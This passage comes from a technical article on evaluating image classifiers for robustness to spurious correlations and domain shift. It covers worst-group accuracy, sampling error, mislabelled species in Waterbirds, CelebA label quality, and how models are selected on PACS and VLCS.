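| Waterbirds | 0 | 0.45 | Calculated from background alone |
| CelebA, standard version | 0 | 0.02 | Calculated from gender alone |

The estimates and the calculated figures aren't directly comparable. For the modified CelebA, the calculation from gender alone gives 0.44, while the estimate is 0.29. The estimates are also rough. When Ye and colleagues tried other networks on PACS, some estimates of diversity shift exceeded 1, the maximum possible by definition, and one was 2.68. The estimates of correlation shift all stayed close to zero, so the type of shift in PACS is much better established than its size.

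The two versions of CelebA are very different tests. Ye and colleagues selected images so that 94% of the blond people in the training set are women and 94% of the others are men, which makes gender almost as strong a cue as the background in Waterbirds. They then made all four groups equally common in the test set. In the standard version, only 48% of the people who aren't blond are men, and the proportions are nearly the same in both sets, so the link between gender and hair colour barely changes from training to test.

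VLCS is harder to classify. Ye and colleagues name both it and PACS as examples of diversity shift, but they didn't measure the shift in VLCS. All its domains are photographs of the same five kinds of object, so many features probably occur in every domain, and their links to the labels may well also change between domains. For instance, a street scene could be better evidence for "car" in one collection than in another.

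Neither measure includes differences in class proportions, because Ye and colleagues weight every class equally before estimating anything. The scarcity of houses in Sketch and of birds in SUN09 therefore doesn't affect their figures, though it can still affect a model's accuracy.

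## How is worst-group accuracy calculated, and how precise is it?

To calculate worst-group accuracy, researchers first measure a model's accuracy on each group. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ test images, this is the share the model labels correctly,

$$\mathrm{acc}_g(f) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The worst-group accuracy is then

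$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_g \mathrm{acc}_g(f).$$

Researchers use the group labels only to sort the test images for scoring. The model itself gets just the image.

A model with 60% accuracy on one group and 99% on the other three has the same worst-group accuracy, 60%, as a model with 60% on all four. The score also doesn't show which group is worst, and this can change with the training settings. Sagawa and colleagues tried a version of group DRO that adds $C/\sqrt{m_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $m_g$ is the number of training images in the group, so that small groups count for more. With $C = 0$, waterbirds on land had the lowest validation accuracy. With $C = 2$, the groups had roughly equal accuracy, and with $C = 4$, accuracy improved for waterbirds on land but fell for landbirds on land.

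### Three kinds of average

Papers usually report an average accuracy next to the worst-group accuracy, but they don't all calculate that average the same way. The table lists a Waterbirds model's accuracy on each of the four groups (99%, 80%, 60% and 95%) and each group's weight in each score.

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
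| Accuracy on the group | 99% | 80% | 60% | 95% | |
| Weights from the training set | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 96.9% |
| Weights from the test set | 38.9% | 38.9% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 86.8% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 83.5% |
| Worst group only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The three averages differ by up to 13 points for the same predictions. Sagawa and colleagues use training weights on Waterbirds, as do Jo and colleagues, to estimate accuracy on new data with the same mix of groups as the training set. Yang and colleagues count every test image equally and separately report an "adjusted accuracy" with equal group weights. Their ERM model averages 84.1% on Waterbirds, against 97.3% for the one from Sagawa and colleagues, even though its worst-group accuracy is higher (69.1% against 60.0%). Most of the gap in averages comes from the weights, since the older model would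 average about 86.7% if every test image counted equally.

On CelebA, training and test weights give nearly the same result because the groups have similar shares in both sets. But the ERM model that Yang and colleagues trained gets 95.1% over all test images and only 86.9% with equal weights, which raise the share of blond men in the score from 0.9% to 25%.

Comparisons are misleading when one table mixes these averages. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) defines average accuracy as the plain mean over groups. Its method gets 89.6% on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, but the same table gives 97.3% for ERM, which is a training-weighted figure. The method therefore appears to lower average accuracy by almost 8 points. With equal group weights, ERM gets only 83.4%, about 6 points below the new method. The new method does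 trail ERM when both use training weights, because its worst-group accuracy of 89.0% and plain mean of 89.6% imply a training-weighted average of at most 90.8%.

The same table lists group DRO with an average accuracy of 97.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%, but these figures come from two different models. In the results from Sagawa and colleagues, the model trained with default settings averaged 97.4% and got 76.9% on its worst group. Another model, trained for one pass through the data, averaged 93.2% and got 86.0% on its worst group.

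### Worst-group scores on PACS and VLCS

PACS and VLCS have no agreed worst-group score. The standard result is the mean of the accuracies on the four held-out domains, as in the formula that *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) gives for PACS. One alternative is the accuracy on the worst held-out domain,

$$\min_d \mathrm{acc}_d(f_{-d}),$$

where $f_{-d}$ is again the model trained without domain $d$. Readers can work this out from any paper that lists the four accuracies, and it can change the ranking. The next table uses PACS results from *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026). CORAL is a method that makes the mean and covariance of a network's features match across domains, and Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

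| Method | Mean over held-out domains | Worst held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2% | 78.8% |
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.3% |
| Mixup | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Group DRO | 84.4% | 78.3% |

All four methods are least accurate on the sketch domain. CORAL has the highest mean accuracy, but ranking the methods by sketch accuracy instead puts ERM ahead of CORAL and group DRO ahead of Mixup.

The mean can also hide differences between two versions of the same method. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists two sets of ERM results on VLCS, one from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and one from its own hyperparameter search. The means are close, at 77.6% and 77.9%, but accuracy on the worst domain is 67.9% for the first and 63.9% for the second.

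Worst held-out-domain accuracy has a similar formula to worst-group accuracy, but it is the minimum over four separately trained models. Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on one model's accuracy on any mixture of the groups, while the worst held-out-domain accuracy is not such a bound for any of the four models. ERM's 79.3% on PACS is the accuracy of the model trained without sketches, and it doesn't show how the model trained without photos would do on a fifth style. Yu and colleagues note that the formal goal of domain generalization refers to a single test domain, so the four accuracies measure performance on four separate problems.

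A different split avoids this problem. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) trains each model on two PACS domains and tests it on the other two. An ERM model trained on art and photos got 74.9% on cartoons and 69.8% on sketches, so 69.8% is a single model's lowest accuracy across two unseen domains. However, this split makes the training set smaller and less varied.

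*On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (2022) does report worst-domain accuracy, using a version of PACS in which some classes are rare. ERM averages 97.1% across the domains and gets 95.8% on the worst one, which is again Sketch. But these models train on images from all four domains, so the worst-domain figure is closer to worst-group accuracy on CelebA than to accuracy on an unseen style.

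The other alternative is the accuracy on the worst combination of domain and class,

$$\min_{d,\,y} \mathrm{acc}_{d,y}(f_{-d}),$$

which takes the lowest of 28 accuracies on PACS or 20 on VLCS. The detailed tables in the papers above give one accuracy per domain with no breakdown by class, so readers can't calculate it from them. *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* goes part of the way, with separate accuracies for cases with many, medium and few training images. The "few" column is much less stable than the average. Its reported spread reaches 3.6 points, while the spread of the average is never above 0.5 for the same methods.

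### How much a score depends on the test images

A test group is a sample of all the images of that kind, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If the images are independent and the model's true accuracy on the group is $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}.$$

About 95% of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true value. The table shows the standard error for a model with a true accuracy of 90%.

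| Group | Images | Effect of one image | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds test: landbirds on water | 2,255 | 0.04 points | 0.6 points |
| Waterbirds test: waterbirds on land | 642 | 0.16 points | 1.2 points |
| CelebA test: blond men | 180 | 0.56 points | 2.2 points |
| Waterbirds validation: waterbirds on land | 133 | 0.75 points | 2.6 points |
| PACS: houses in Sketch | 80 | 1.25 points | 3.4 points |
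| VLCS: birds in SUN09 | 21 | 4.8 points | 6.5 points |

A model that gets 90% of blond men right in general could easily score between 86% and 94% on the CelebA test set. The validation group of 133 is noisier than the matching test group, so it is unreliable for choosing between models that are a point or two apart.

Sagawa and colleagues report this standard error in one of their tables. Their best group DRO models have worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, with a standard error of 1.1 points, and 88.9% on CelebA, with a standard error of 2.3 points. These errors match what the formula gives for 642 and 180 images, respectively.

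For CelebA the true standard error is probably larger, because several of the 180 images may show the same man. Suppose they showed 60 men three times each, and the model got all three images of each man right or all three wrong. The test would then contain only 60 independent cases, and the standard error at 90% accuracy would be 3.9 points.

### Why repeated runs don't capture this error

Most of these papers report a different kind of spread. Researchers train the same method several times with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the training images, and give the variation between runs after a ± sign. Jo and colleagues report 90.6 ± 0.2 for group DRO on Waterbirds. The 0.2 is not comparable to the standard error of 1.1 on the 91.4% figure, which is over five times as large, because the 0.2 measures only variation between training runs.

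All the runs use the same test images. If the 642 waterbirds on land happen to be unusually easy, every run scores too high by a similar amount, and averaging the runs doesn't correct it. Let $\sigma_T$ be the error from the choice of test images and $\sigma_R$ the variation between runs. The error of a mean over $k$ runs is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{k}}.$$

With $\sigma_T = 1.2$, $\sigma_R = 0.2$ and three runs, this is still 1.2 points. The figure for $\sigma_T$ is a slight overestimate if the runs fail on different images, because averaging then reduces some of the chance error. More runs cannot remove the chance error that all the runs share.

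Variation between runs is sometimes larger than sampling error. The ERM model from Yang and colleagues has a spread of 4.7 points on the worst Waterbirds group. Variation between runs can also be larger on PACS, where the big test domains keep sampling error small. *SWAD* (2021), a paper on a domain generalization method, reports standard errors over three runs of 0.5 to 2.3 points on sketches, depending on the method, while the error from sampling 3,929 sketches is about 0.7 points. A careful comparison of methods should account for both sampling error and variation between runs.

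### Comparing two models on the same images

Two models tested on the same images share much of their sampling error. If the test set contains some very blurred pictures, both models lose accuracy on them, and the difference between the models hardly changes. A paired test accounts for this by using only the images on which the models disagree.

Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

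$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with reweighting by group. On CelebA, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% and reweighting had 83.3%, which means they classified 160 and 150 of the 180 blond men correctly. The 5.6-point lead is therefore a difference of ten images. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points, so the lead is about one and a half standard errors.

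A paired test could make the lead look stronger or leave it much as it was, depending on where the errors fall:

- If group DRO got ten more images right and lost none, then $b = 10$ and $c = 0$. Equally good models would produce so one-sided a split about 0.2% of the time.
- If it gained 22 and lost 12, the lead is the same, but equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

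The published accuracies are consistent with both cases, so researchers need each model's prediction for every image to tell them apart. Pairing the predictions also works only within a group. When two models have different worst groups, their worst-group accuracies come from different images, so it makes more sense to compare the models group by group.

### Why the minimum is too low on average

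The accuracy on a single group is as likely to be a little too high as a little too low. The minimum over several groups is different, because it picks out whichever group had the worst luck. If two groups have the same true accuracy $p$ and standard errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the expected minimum is approximately

$$p - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\pi}}.$$

If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of two groups of 642 images, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average 89.3%. For blond men and blond women on CelebA, also with a true accuracy of 90% each, it will average 89.1%. This downward bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the groups get larger. If a VLCS model had a true accuracy of 90% on all 20 combinations of domain and class, and each contained 100 test images, the lowest of the 20 measured accuracies would average about 84%. Many of the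 real combinations contain fewer than 100 test images.

The bias almost disappears when one group is clearly harder than the rest, as it is for the standard ERM model on Waterbirds. It therefore mainly lowers the scores of methods that make the groups equally accurate. For example, a model with true accuracies of 90% on both waterbird groups and a model with 90% on one and 95% on the other both have a true worst-group accuracy of 90%. On average, though, the first will score 89.3% and the second 90.0%. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove this difference, because every run uses the same test images.

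### How close the leading methods are

Jo and colleagues compare their method with nine others. Their method extends group DRO to allow for changes within groups. The table shows the four methods with the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and their results on CelebA. Progressive data expansion starts training on a small set with balanced groups and adds more data in stages. The version of last-layer retraining used here fits the new layer to training images.

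| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 90.4 ± 0.3 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3 ± 0.3 | 91.0 ± 0.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 80.7 ± 2.4 |

The four Waterbirds scores lie within 0.6 points of each other, which is half a standard error for a single score and less than the bias in the example above. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for each method, the gap between first and fourth place is about four images. On CelebA, the best seven of the ten methods span a wider range, from 88.8% to 91.0%, but with only 180 blond men, that gap is also about four images. Yang and colleagues found a similar cluster on CelebA when every method had group labels for both training and validation, with the best four between 89.0% and 90.4%.

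Sampling error is unlikely to explain larger gaps. ERM gets 62.6% on Waterbirds in the comparison by Jo and colleagues, about 13 standard errors below their own method, and no plausible choice of test images would close that gap. On CelebA, their method and last-layer retraining differ by 9.7 points, which is about two and a half standard errors even without a paired test. Group DRO gets 90.6% on Waterbirds in Jo and colleagues' table but 78.6% in the one from Yang and colleagues. Both teams used the same test set, so the difference must come from how they trained and chose their models.

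Researchers would need about 20,000 test images of waterbirds on land to distinguish two methods with accuracies near 90% and a true gap of 0.6 points, if they require that gap to equal two standard errors. A paired test would need about 5,600 if the methods' predictions differed on only 5% of the images. The bird collection behind Waterbirds has 11,788 photographs in total, and most show landbirds.

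## Are the labels right, and do the groups capture what they are meant to?

The margins of error above assume that every test image has the right label. In Waterbirds, three entire species are mislabeled. In CelebA, people often disagree about who is blond, and a few doubtful labels can change the score because the test set has only 180 images of blond men.

### Three land species labelled as waterbirds

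Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues reported in *MaskTune* (2022) that Waterbirds labels some landbirds as waterbirds, and attributed the errors to similar species names. Jo and colleagues identified the mislabeled species as the Western Wood Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark.

The likely cause is a text search for "tern", a name on the list of seabirds, which also matches the end of "eastern" and "western". Twelve of the 200 species names in CUB contain those letters. Seven of them are terns, two are other waterbirds (the Western Grebe and Western Gull), and the remaining three are the mislabelled species. The Green-tailed Towhee, a relative of the Eastern Towhee without "tern" in its name, is labelled correctly.

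Four years after the first report, the same three mistakes appear in the table of all 200 species labels in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests ways to correct single facts in models that take both images and text. It uses the original CUB photographs and a "land" or "water" label for each species to test whether a corrected model relies on the bird or the background.

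The mistakes probably matter more there than in Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues chose photographs for which two models' answers differed from the label, then used the label as the correction. A model that rightly calls a Western Meadowlark a landbird would count as wrong, and the edit would introduce the error. In their test set, 190 of the 500 photographs to be corrected show a bird labelled as a waterbird against a land background, the group where most pictures of meadowlarks and towhees would end up.

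Some other labels look odd but follow from the class definitions. Sagawa's team defined waterbirds as seabirds and waterfowl, so the five kingfisher species and two waterthrush species in CUB count as landbirds even though they feed in or beside water. These labels are correct for the Waterbirds dataset but more doubtful when the question is about habitat, as in the prompts Wang's team used.

### How many images are affected?

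CUB has 11,788 photographs, or about 59 per species, so the three species should account for roughly 177 of the 2,663 images labelled "waterbird". The table gives estimates of how many fall in each part of the dataset, assuming each species has the average number of photographs.

| | Labelled "waterbird" | Of these, really landbirds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,113 | about 72 | 6.5% |
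| Validation | 266 | about 18 | 6.8% |
| Test | 1,284 | about 87 | 6.8% |

About half of the 87 test images of landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds have a land background. As a result, about 43 of the 642 images in the waterbirds-on-land group, which usually determines the score, show landbirds. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score about 93% on that group.

This isn't a strict ceiling, because the training set has the same errors and a model can learn them. Let $m$ be the share of the group with wrong labels, $a$ the model's accuracy on the genuine waterbirds and $r$ the rate at which it calls the mislabelled birds waterbirds. The measured accuracy is then

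$$(1-m)\,a + m\,r.$$

With $m = 0.068$, a measured accuracy of 90.6% could mean 97.2% on genuine waterbirds if the model never repeats the labelling error ($r = 0$), or 89.9% if it always does ($r = 1$). This range of about 7 points is far wider than the 0.6 points that separate the four leading methods in the comparison by Jo's team. The order of those methods could depend partly on how often each one repeats the error by classifying a meadowlark as a waterbird.

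The error can also favour models that rely on the background. About 68 of the 72 mislabelled training images are expected to have a water background, so a model can fit those images without learning anything about the species. In the test set, a model that goes by the background will be marked correct on the mislabelled birds on water and incorrect on those on land.

### What happens when researchers correct the labels

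Jo's team built a harder version of Waterbirds, which left the three species out of the minority group. Two methods still scored higher on it than on the standard version, and the team attributed this to the wrong labels. To check, they corrected the labels in the standard dataset and tested both methods again. Asgari Taghanaki's team corrected the labels too, but also removed some images. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the variation between runs. The first column comes from the comparison by Jo's team.

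| Method | Original labels | Species relabelled | Species relabelled and some images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 ± 0.3 | | 80.8 ± 1.3 |
| MaskTune | | | 86.4 ± 1.9 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 89.3 ± 3.1 |
| Extension of group DRO by Jo's team | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | |

Relabelling raised group DRO's score by 3.5 points and its extension's by 4.3. Both gains are plausible for a group in which almost 7% of the labels were wrong. The extension's lead grew from 0.2 to 1.0 points, but a score of 95% on about 600 images has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the lead could still be due to chance. Only these two methods were retested, so we don't know how the rest of the ranking would change.

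Better test labels may not explain the whole gain, because relabelling also changes the training set. The 68 or so mislabelled birds on water become landbirds, so the minority group of landbirds on water grows from 184 images to about 252. Landbirds then make up 20% of the training images with a water background, up from 15%, so water becomes weaker evidence for "waterbird". To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train a model on the original labels and score it on the corrected ones.

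The ERM result needs more caution. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say that its worst-group accuracy rose from 60% to 80.8% after they fixed the dataset, but the 60% is the published figure from 2019, not a new run under their own training settings. Other teams have since got between 62.6% and 73.8% from ERM on the original labels.

The wrong test labels can explain only a small part of that 20.8-point rise. A model with 60% accuracy gets 385 of the 642 waterbirds on land right. Even if all 43 mislabelled birds were among its mistakes, leaving them out would raise its accuracy only to 64% (385 of 599). The rest of the rise must come from the changed training data, the removed images or different training settings.

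On the cleaned dataset, group DRO beats ERM by 8.5 points, compared with 28 points in the original-label results from Jo's team. It would be useful to know how much of this difference comes from cleaning the data and how much from a better-tuned ERM model. If cleaning caused most of it, the standard benchmark greatly overstates what group DRO adds, but if tuning did, the label errors have little to do with it.

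Most researchers have a practical reason to keep the original labels, since scores on a corrected copy can't be compared with years of published results. There are also at least two corrected versions, and group DRO's scores on them differ by almost 5 points. A paper could avoid the problem by reporting the same model's scores on both the original and corrected labels, which takes no extra training.

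### Backgrounds that contain birds or water

Asgari Taghanaki's team also found that some of the Places scenes already had birds in them. Once another bird is pasted in, such a picture can show both a landbird and a waterbird under the single label "landbird". The team removed these pictures by hand but doesn't say how many there were. This probably affects landbirds on water most, because birds in an ocean or lake scene are likely to be waterbirds. If a model classifies such a picture as a waterbird, it might be using the water or a gull in the original scene.

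The background labels have a similar weakness, because they come from the scene's category and not from what is visible in the finished picture. A photograph of a natural lake may be mostly trees, a forest scene may contain a stream, and the pasted bird may cover the part that shows whether the scene is land or water. Cutting the bird out of its original photograph doesn't fix these problems, and a mask that is too large can carry over a rim of the old background.

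A few wrong background labels would distort the results less than the wrong species labels. Suppose 5% of the waterbirds labeled "on land" were in front of visible water. The original ERM model classified 95% of waterbirds on water correctly, so its measured accuracy of 60% on the land group would correspond to about 58% on pictures that show only land. For a method with similar accuracy on both backgrounds, the wrong labels would barely change the measured accuracy.

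One way to check the backgrounds is to ask a vision-language model about each picture. Wang's team kept the original backgrounds of all 11,788 CUB photographs, so they needed labels for them. They asked LLaVA, an openly available model, whether each background contained any water, including ponds and streams. Asking the same question about the finished Waterbirds images would give a rough count of scenes that don't match their category, although someone would also need to check the model's answers for mistakes.

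### Who counts as blond?

For CelebA there is no species list to compare the labels with. Wu and colleagues therefore measured their quality in three ways.

First, two annotators separately judged all 40 attributes for 1,000 randomly chosen images. They agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes. For high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face, they agreed on about half the images, as random guessing would give. Next, the researchers looked for duplicate photographs within CelebA, using face-recognition software to find very similar pictures of the same person and then discarding by eye any that weren't duplicates. This left 5,068 pairs, and every attribute had contradictory values for some of them. Finally, they audited the 12 more consistent attributes, checking at least 500 images with each original value and discussing any disagreement until they reached a consensus.

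The table shows the results for the two attributes that define the CelebA groups.

| | Blond_Hair | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the two annotators disagreed | 101 of 1,000 | 23 of 1,000 |
| Duplicate pairs with contradictory labels | 112 of 5,068 | 12 of 5,068 |
| Errors among images labelled "yes" | Not audited | 4.2% |
| Errors among images labelled "no" | Not audited | 0.2% |

Agreement on 90% of images is weak evidence that the Blond_Hair labels are reliable, because most people in CelebA are clearly not blond. The original labels mark about 15% of the images as blond, or 150 in 1,000. If each annotator had marked 150, 101 disagreements would mean that both had marked only about 100 of the same images. They would have disagreed about half of the people whom either one called blond.

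Some of this may be because Wu's team had cropped the images to the face, cutting off part of the hair. The boundary with brown is also hard to draw, and the annotators disagreed about brown hair on 284 of the 1,000 images.

The labels look more reliable when judged by the duplicates, since only 112 pairs (2.2%) have contradictory hair labels. But because blond hair is rare, 7% of the 1,606 images labelled "blond" in the set have an identical face elsewhere in CelebA labelled "not blond".

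Comparing duplicate images reveals a labelling mistake only when the two copies have different labels. If the labelling company always counted light brown hair as blond, both copies would have the same label and the comparison would miss the mistake. For Male, the two kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile. If 4.2% of the "male" labels were wrong and the errors on the two copies were independent, about 180 duplicate pairs should have had conflicting labels, but only 12 did. Either the company repeated its mistakes on both copies, or the annotators misjudged some of the cropped faces.

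### Small error rates, large effects on blond men

The group of blond men is tiny compared with two very large groups, so images from the large groups that are wrongly labelled as blond men could make up a sizeable part of it, even if such errors are rare.

The best CelebA methods in the comparison by Jo's team have worst-group accuracies of about 91%. If blond men are their worst group, they misclassify about 16 of the 180 men labelled "blond" in the test set. The test set also contains 7,535 men labelled "not blond". If the company had wrongly labelled one in every 470 non-blond men as blond, about 16 of the 180 would be mislabelled, and a model that judged every man's hair correctly would also score 91%. Among the duplicates, about one in 76 images labelled "not blond" has a duplicate labelled "blond". That is about six times the one-in-470 rate, although it covers women as well as men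 and doesn't show which label is wrong.

Gender labels could have a similar effect. The training set has 68,261 images labelled "male". If the audit's 4.2% holds for them, about 2,900 show someone whom the annotators would call a woman. If those people are blond as often as the other women in the training set (24%), about 690 of them are in the group of 1,387 "blond men", making up half of it. If they are blond only as often as the men (2%), the number is about 60. The audit of 500 images can't show which estimate is closer, because it found just 21 such errors and the published error rates aren't broken down by hair colour.

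Dark-haired men mislabeled as blond lower a good classifier's score on the "blond men" group, while blond women mislabeled as men raise the score of a classifier that associates blond hair with women. These errors can offset each other, so the score could look reasonable even if both were common.

According to Wu's team, an earlier check by Terhörst and colleagues covered 50 "yes" and 50 "no" images for every attribute and also found that most wrong labels were "yes" labels. The most useful check for this benchmark would be much smaller than either study. Several people could record hair colour and apparent gender in the 180 uncropped test images, which would take them an hour or two.

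The duplicates also affect the margin of error. The 5,068 pairs come from 3,094 people, almost a third of everyone in CelebA, so some of the 180 test images of blond men may be copies of each other.

### Cleaning the test set alone can lower scores

An experiment by Wu's team shows that whether a model scores higher once the wrong test labels are gone depends on what it learned from the training labels.

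They chose the attribute "mouth slightly open", for which about 21% of the "no" labels were wrong but only 1.6% of the "yes" labels. They corrected its labels throughout CelebA, checking 60,858 images by hand and using agreement between several classifiers to decide which of the remaining labels to trust. Then they trained four networks on different combinations of old and new labels.

Networks trained and tested on the original labels were right about 94% of the time, but networks trained the same way scored only 85% to 86% against the corrected test labels. Networks trained on corrected labels scored 95% to 95.5% against the corrected test labels and 85% or 86% against the original ones. The networks trained on the original labels had learned to judge open mouths as the company did, including its mistakes, and answers that repeated those mistakes were marked correct on the original test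 set.

The same may be true of blond hair, though the effect could be much larger or smaller. A method with high worst-group accuracy on CelebA is good at predicting which men the labelling company called blond. Without corrected hair labels, we can't tell how closely the company's labels match a careful person's judgement.

### The objection to the gender label

The Male label in CelebA records how someone looked to a stranger in one photograph. The company had to choose "yes" or "no" for each photograph, with no input from the person in it. The label may therefore be wrong about that person's gender, and it has no option for someone who is neither a man nor a woman. More checking cannot fix this. The consensus labels in the audit by Wu's team are two other strangers' impressions, so the 4.2% measures disagreement about appearance.

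Critics can also object to sorting people into two genders by sight. The practice can be disrespectful and harmful to people who are misclassified, and its use in a standard benchmark makes it look like a routine step in building a fair classifier. Group DRO, for example, needs a gender label for each of CelebA's 162,770 training images. Anyone who applied it to photographs of the public would have to collect such labels or guess them.

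The gender label can reasonably be defended as a tool for measurement. The task is to predict hair colour, and the label serves only to check whether the model fails more often on some people than on others. Since the model has only appearance to use, a label for apparent gender is the right one for detecting whether it misclassifies blond people who look like men. Deleting the label would hide such a failure without fixing it.

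This defence works for a narrow claim about apparent gender in celebrity photographs, but not for a claim that a method treats men and women fairly. It also justifies the labels used in testing better than those used in training, and it doesn't settle whether the research needs pictures of people. Waterbirds poses the same technical problem, with a much stronger misleading cue, without using pictures of people. The case for CelebA therefore has to rest on its size and its unedited photographs, and its size is no advantage when testing on blond men.

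### One label for a picture of several things

In VLCS, a correct label can still be an unfair test, because an image may show several of the classes while the standard benchmark accepts only one answer. Three of the four domains consist of whole scenes, and a street scene can easily contain both a person and a car. If the label is "car", a prediction of "person" counts as a mistake, even if someone is standing in front of the car. Khosla's team mostly avoided this problem in the original experiments by testing for each class separately.

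If a share $s$ of the images in a domain show two of the five classes, and nothing indicates which one the label refers to, a model that recognises every object perfectly would still get half of those images wrong on average. Its accuracy would be $1 - s/2$, or 90% if a fifth of the images are ambiguous. A model can do better by learning which object usually gets the label, such as the largest one. But different people labelled the four collections, so a rule learned from three of them may not hold in the fourth. The resulting errors would look like a failure to recognise objects in a new domain, even though they came only from a difference in how people chose the label.

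Caltech-101 pictures usually show a single object, so they should have few such conflicts. Ambiguous labels in the other three domains may therefore partly explain why accuracy is much higher on Caltech-101, but those domains also have smaller objects and busier scenes, which may contribute. Researchers could separate these explanations by marking every one of the five classes visible in each test image and accepting any of them as an answer.

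This should be less of a problem in PACS, where the objects are large and centred. Its doubtful cases are more likely to be crude drawings, such as a sketch that could be a horse or a dog. A few of these would hardly affect accuracy across all 3,929 sketches, but they would matter if researchers scored each class separately. Four wrong labels among the 80 houses would lower a perfect model's accuracy on that class by 5 percentage points.

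## How much does a score depend on how the model was selected?

Researchers train many versions of a model with different settings and report the score of the one that does best on validation data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they usually pick the version with the highest worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to calculate. Methods described as working "without group labels" therefore usually train without them but still use them to select the model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's model by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels.

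### Counting the labels

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) is one such method. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) introduced it in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, and its best version works as follows:

1. Train an ERM model on the training set, and keep a copy from early in training.
2. Run both models on half of the validation set and find images on which they disagree.
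3. Obtain class labels for those images only (as few as 20), and adjust the last layer of the ERM model to fit them.
4. Choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set.

The first three steps use no group labels, but the last needs one for every image in its half.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels for training | 0 | 0 |
| Group labels for selection | about 600 | about 9,930 |
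| Smallest group among them | about 67 waterbirds on land | about 91 blond men |
| Labels compared with training-set size | 12.5% | 6.1% |

LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF still works well with 1% of these labels, which is about six images on Waterbirds and 100 on CelebA. A random draw of either size would contain, on average, less than one image from the smallest group. SELF therefore seems to depend little on careful tuning, but we can't infer from this how other methods would do with so few labels.

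On CelebA, average accuracy is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy when selecting a model, though it needs no group labels. Suppose a change of settings raises accuracy on blond men from 40% to 90%. They make up 182 of the 19,867 validation images, so the average rises by less than half a point, and an equally small loss on everyone else would cancel the gain. Idrissi and colleagues found that selecting by average accuracy could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

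Some papers now show at which stage each method uses group labels. A results table in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) separately marks labels used for training and those used for tuning and early stopping.

### An early warning about PACS

On PACS and VLCS, researchers select a model without information about what the test domain looks like. In PACS, a model's accuracy on photos, paintings and cartoons may not show how well it will do on sketches. For years, researchers had no common rule for choosing a model.

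In April 2020, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi warned in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* that PACS comparisons were inconsistent. One earlier team had held out 10% of its training images for validation instead of following the official split, and two others had used no validation split. Only some teams had used data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Results on such a small dataset also depended on the learning rate and the optimizer, and even the ERM baseline differed between implementations.

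Piratla and colleagues moved their PACS results to an appendix and compared their method only with ERM and another method whose code they could run. Their method averaged 80.7%, the other method 80.4% and ERM 79.1%.

### DomainBed

Three months later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, software for comparing domain generalization methods under the same conditions. The first version of their study covered nine methods. The final version, published in 2021, covers 14 on seven datasets and required training 58,000 models.

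Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to select a model, because any selection rule assumes something about how the test domain relates to the training domains. They compared three rules. With sketches as the test domain on PACS, the rules work like this:

- **Training-domain validation:** Train on 80% of the photos, paintings and cartoons, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the other 20%, about 1,212 images. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
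- **Leave-one-domain-out validation:** For each choice of settings, train three extra models, each without one of the three training domains. Test each on the domain it missed, choose the settings with the best average, and retrain on all three domains. This assumes that sketches differ from the training domains in much the same way as those differ from each other.
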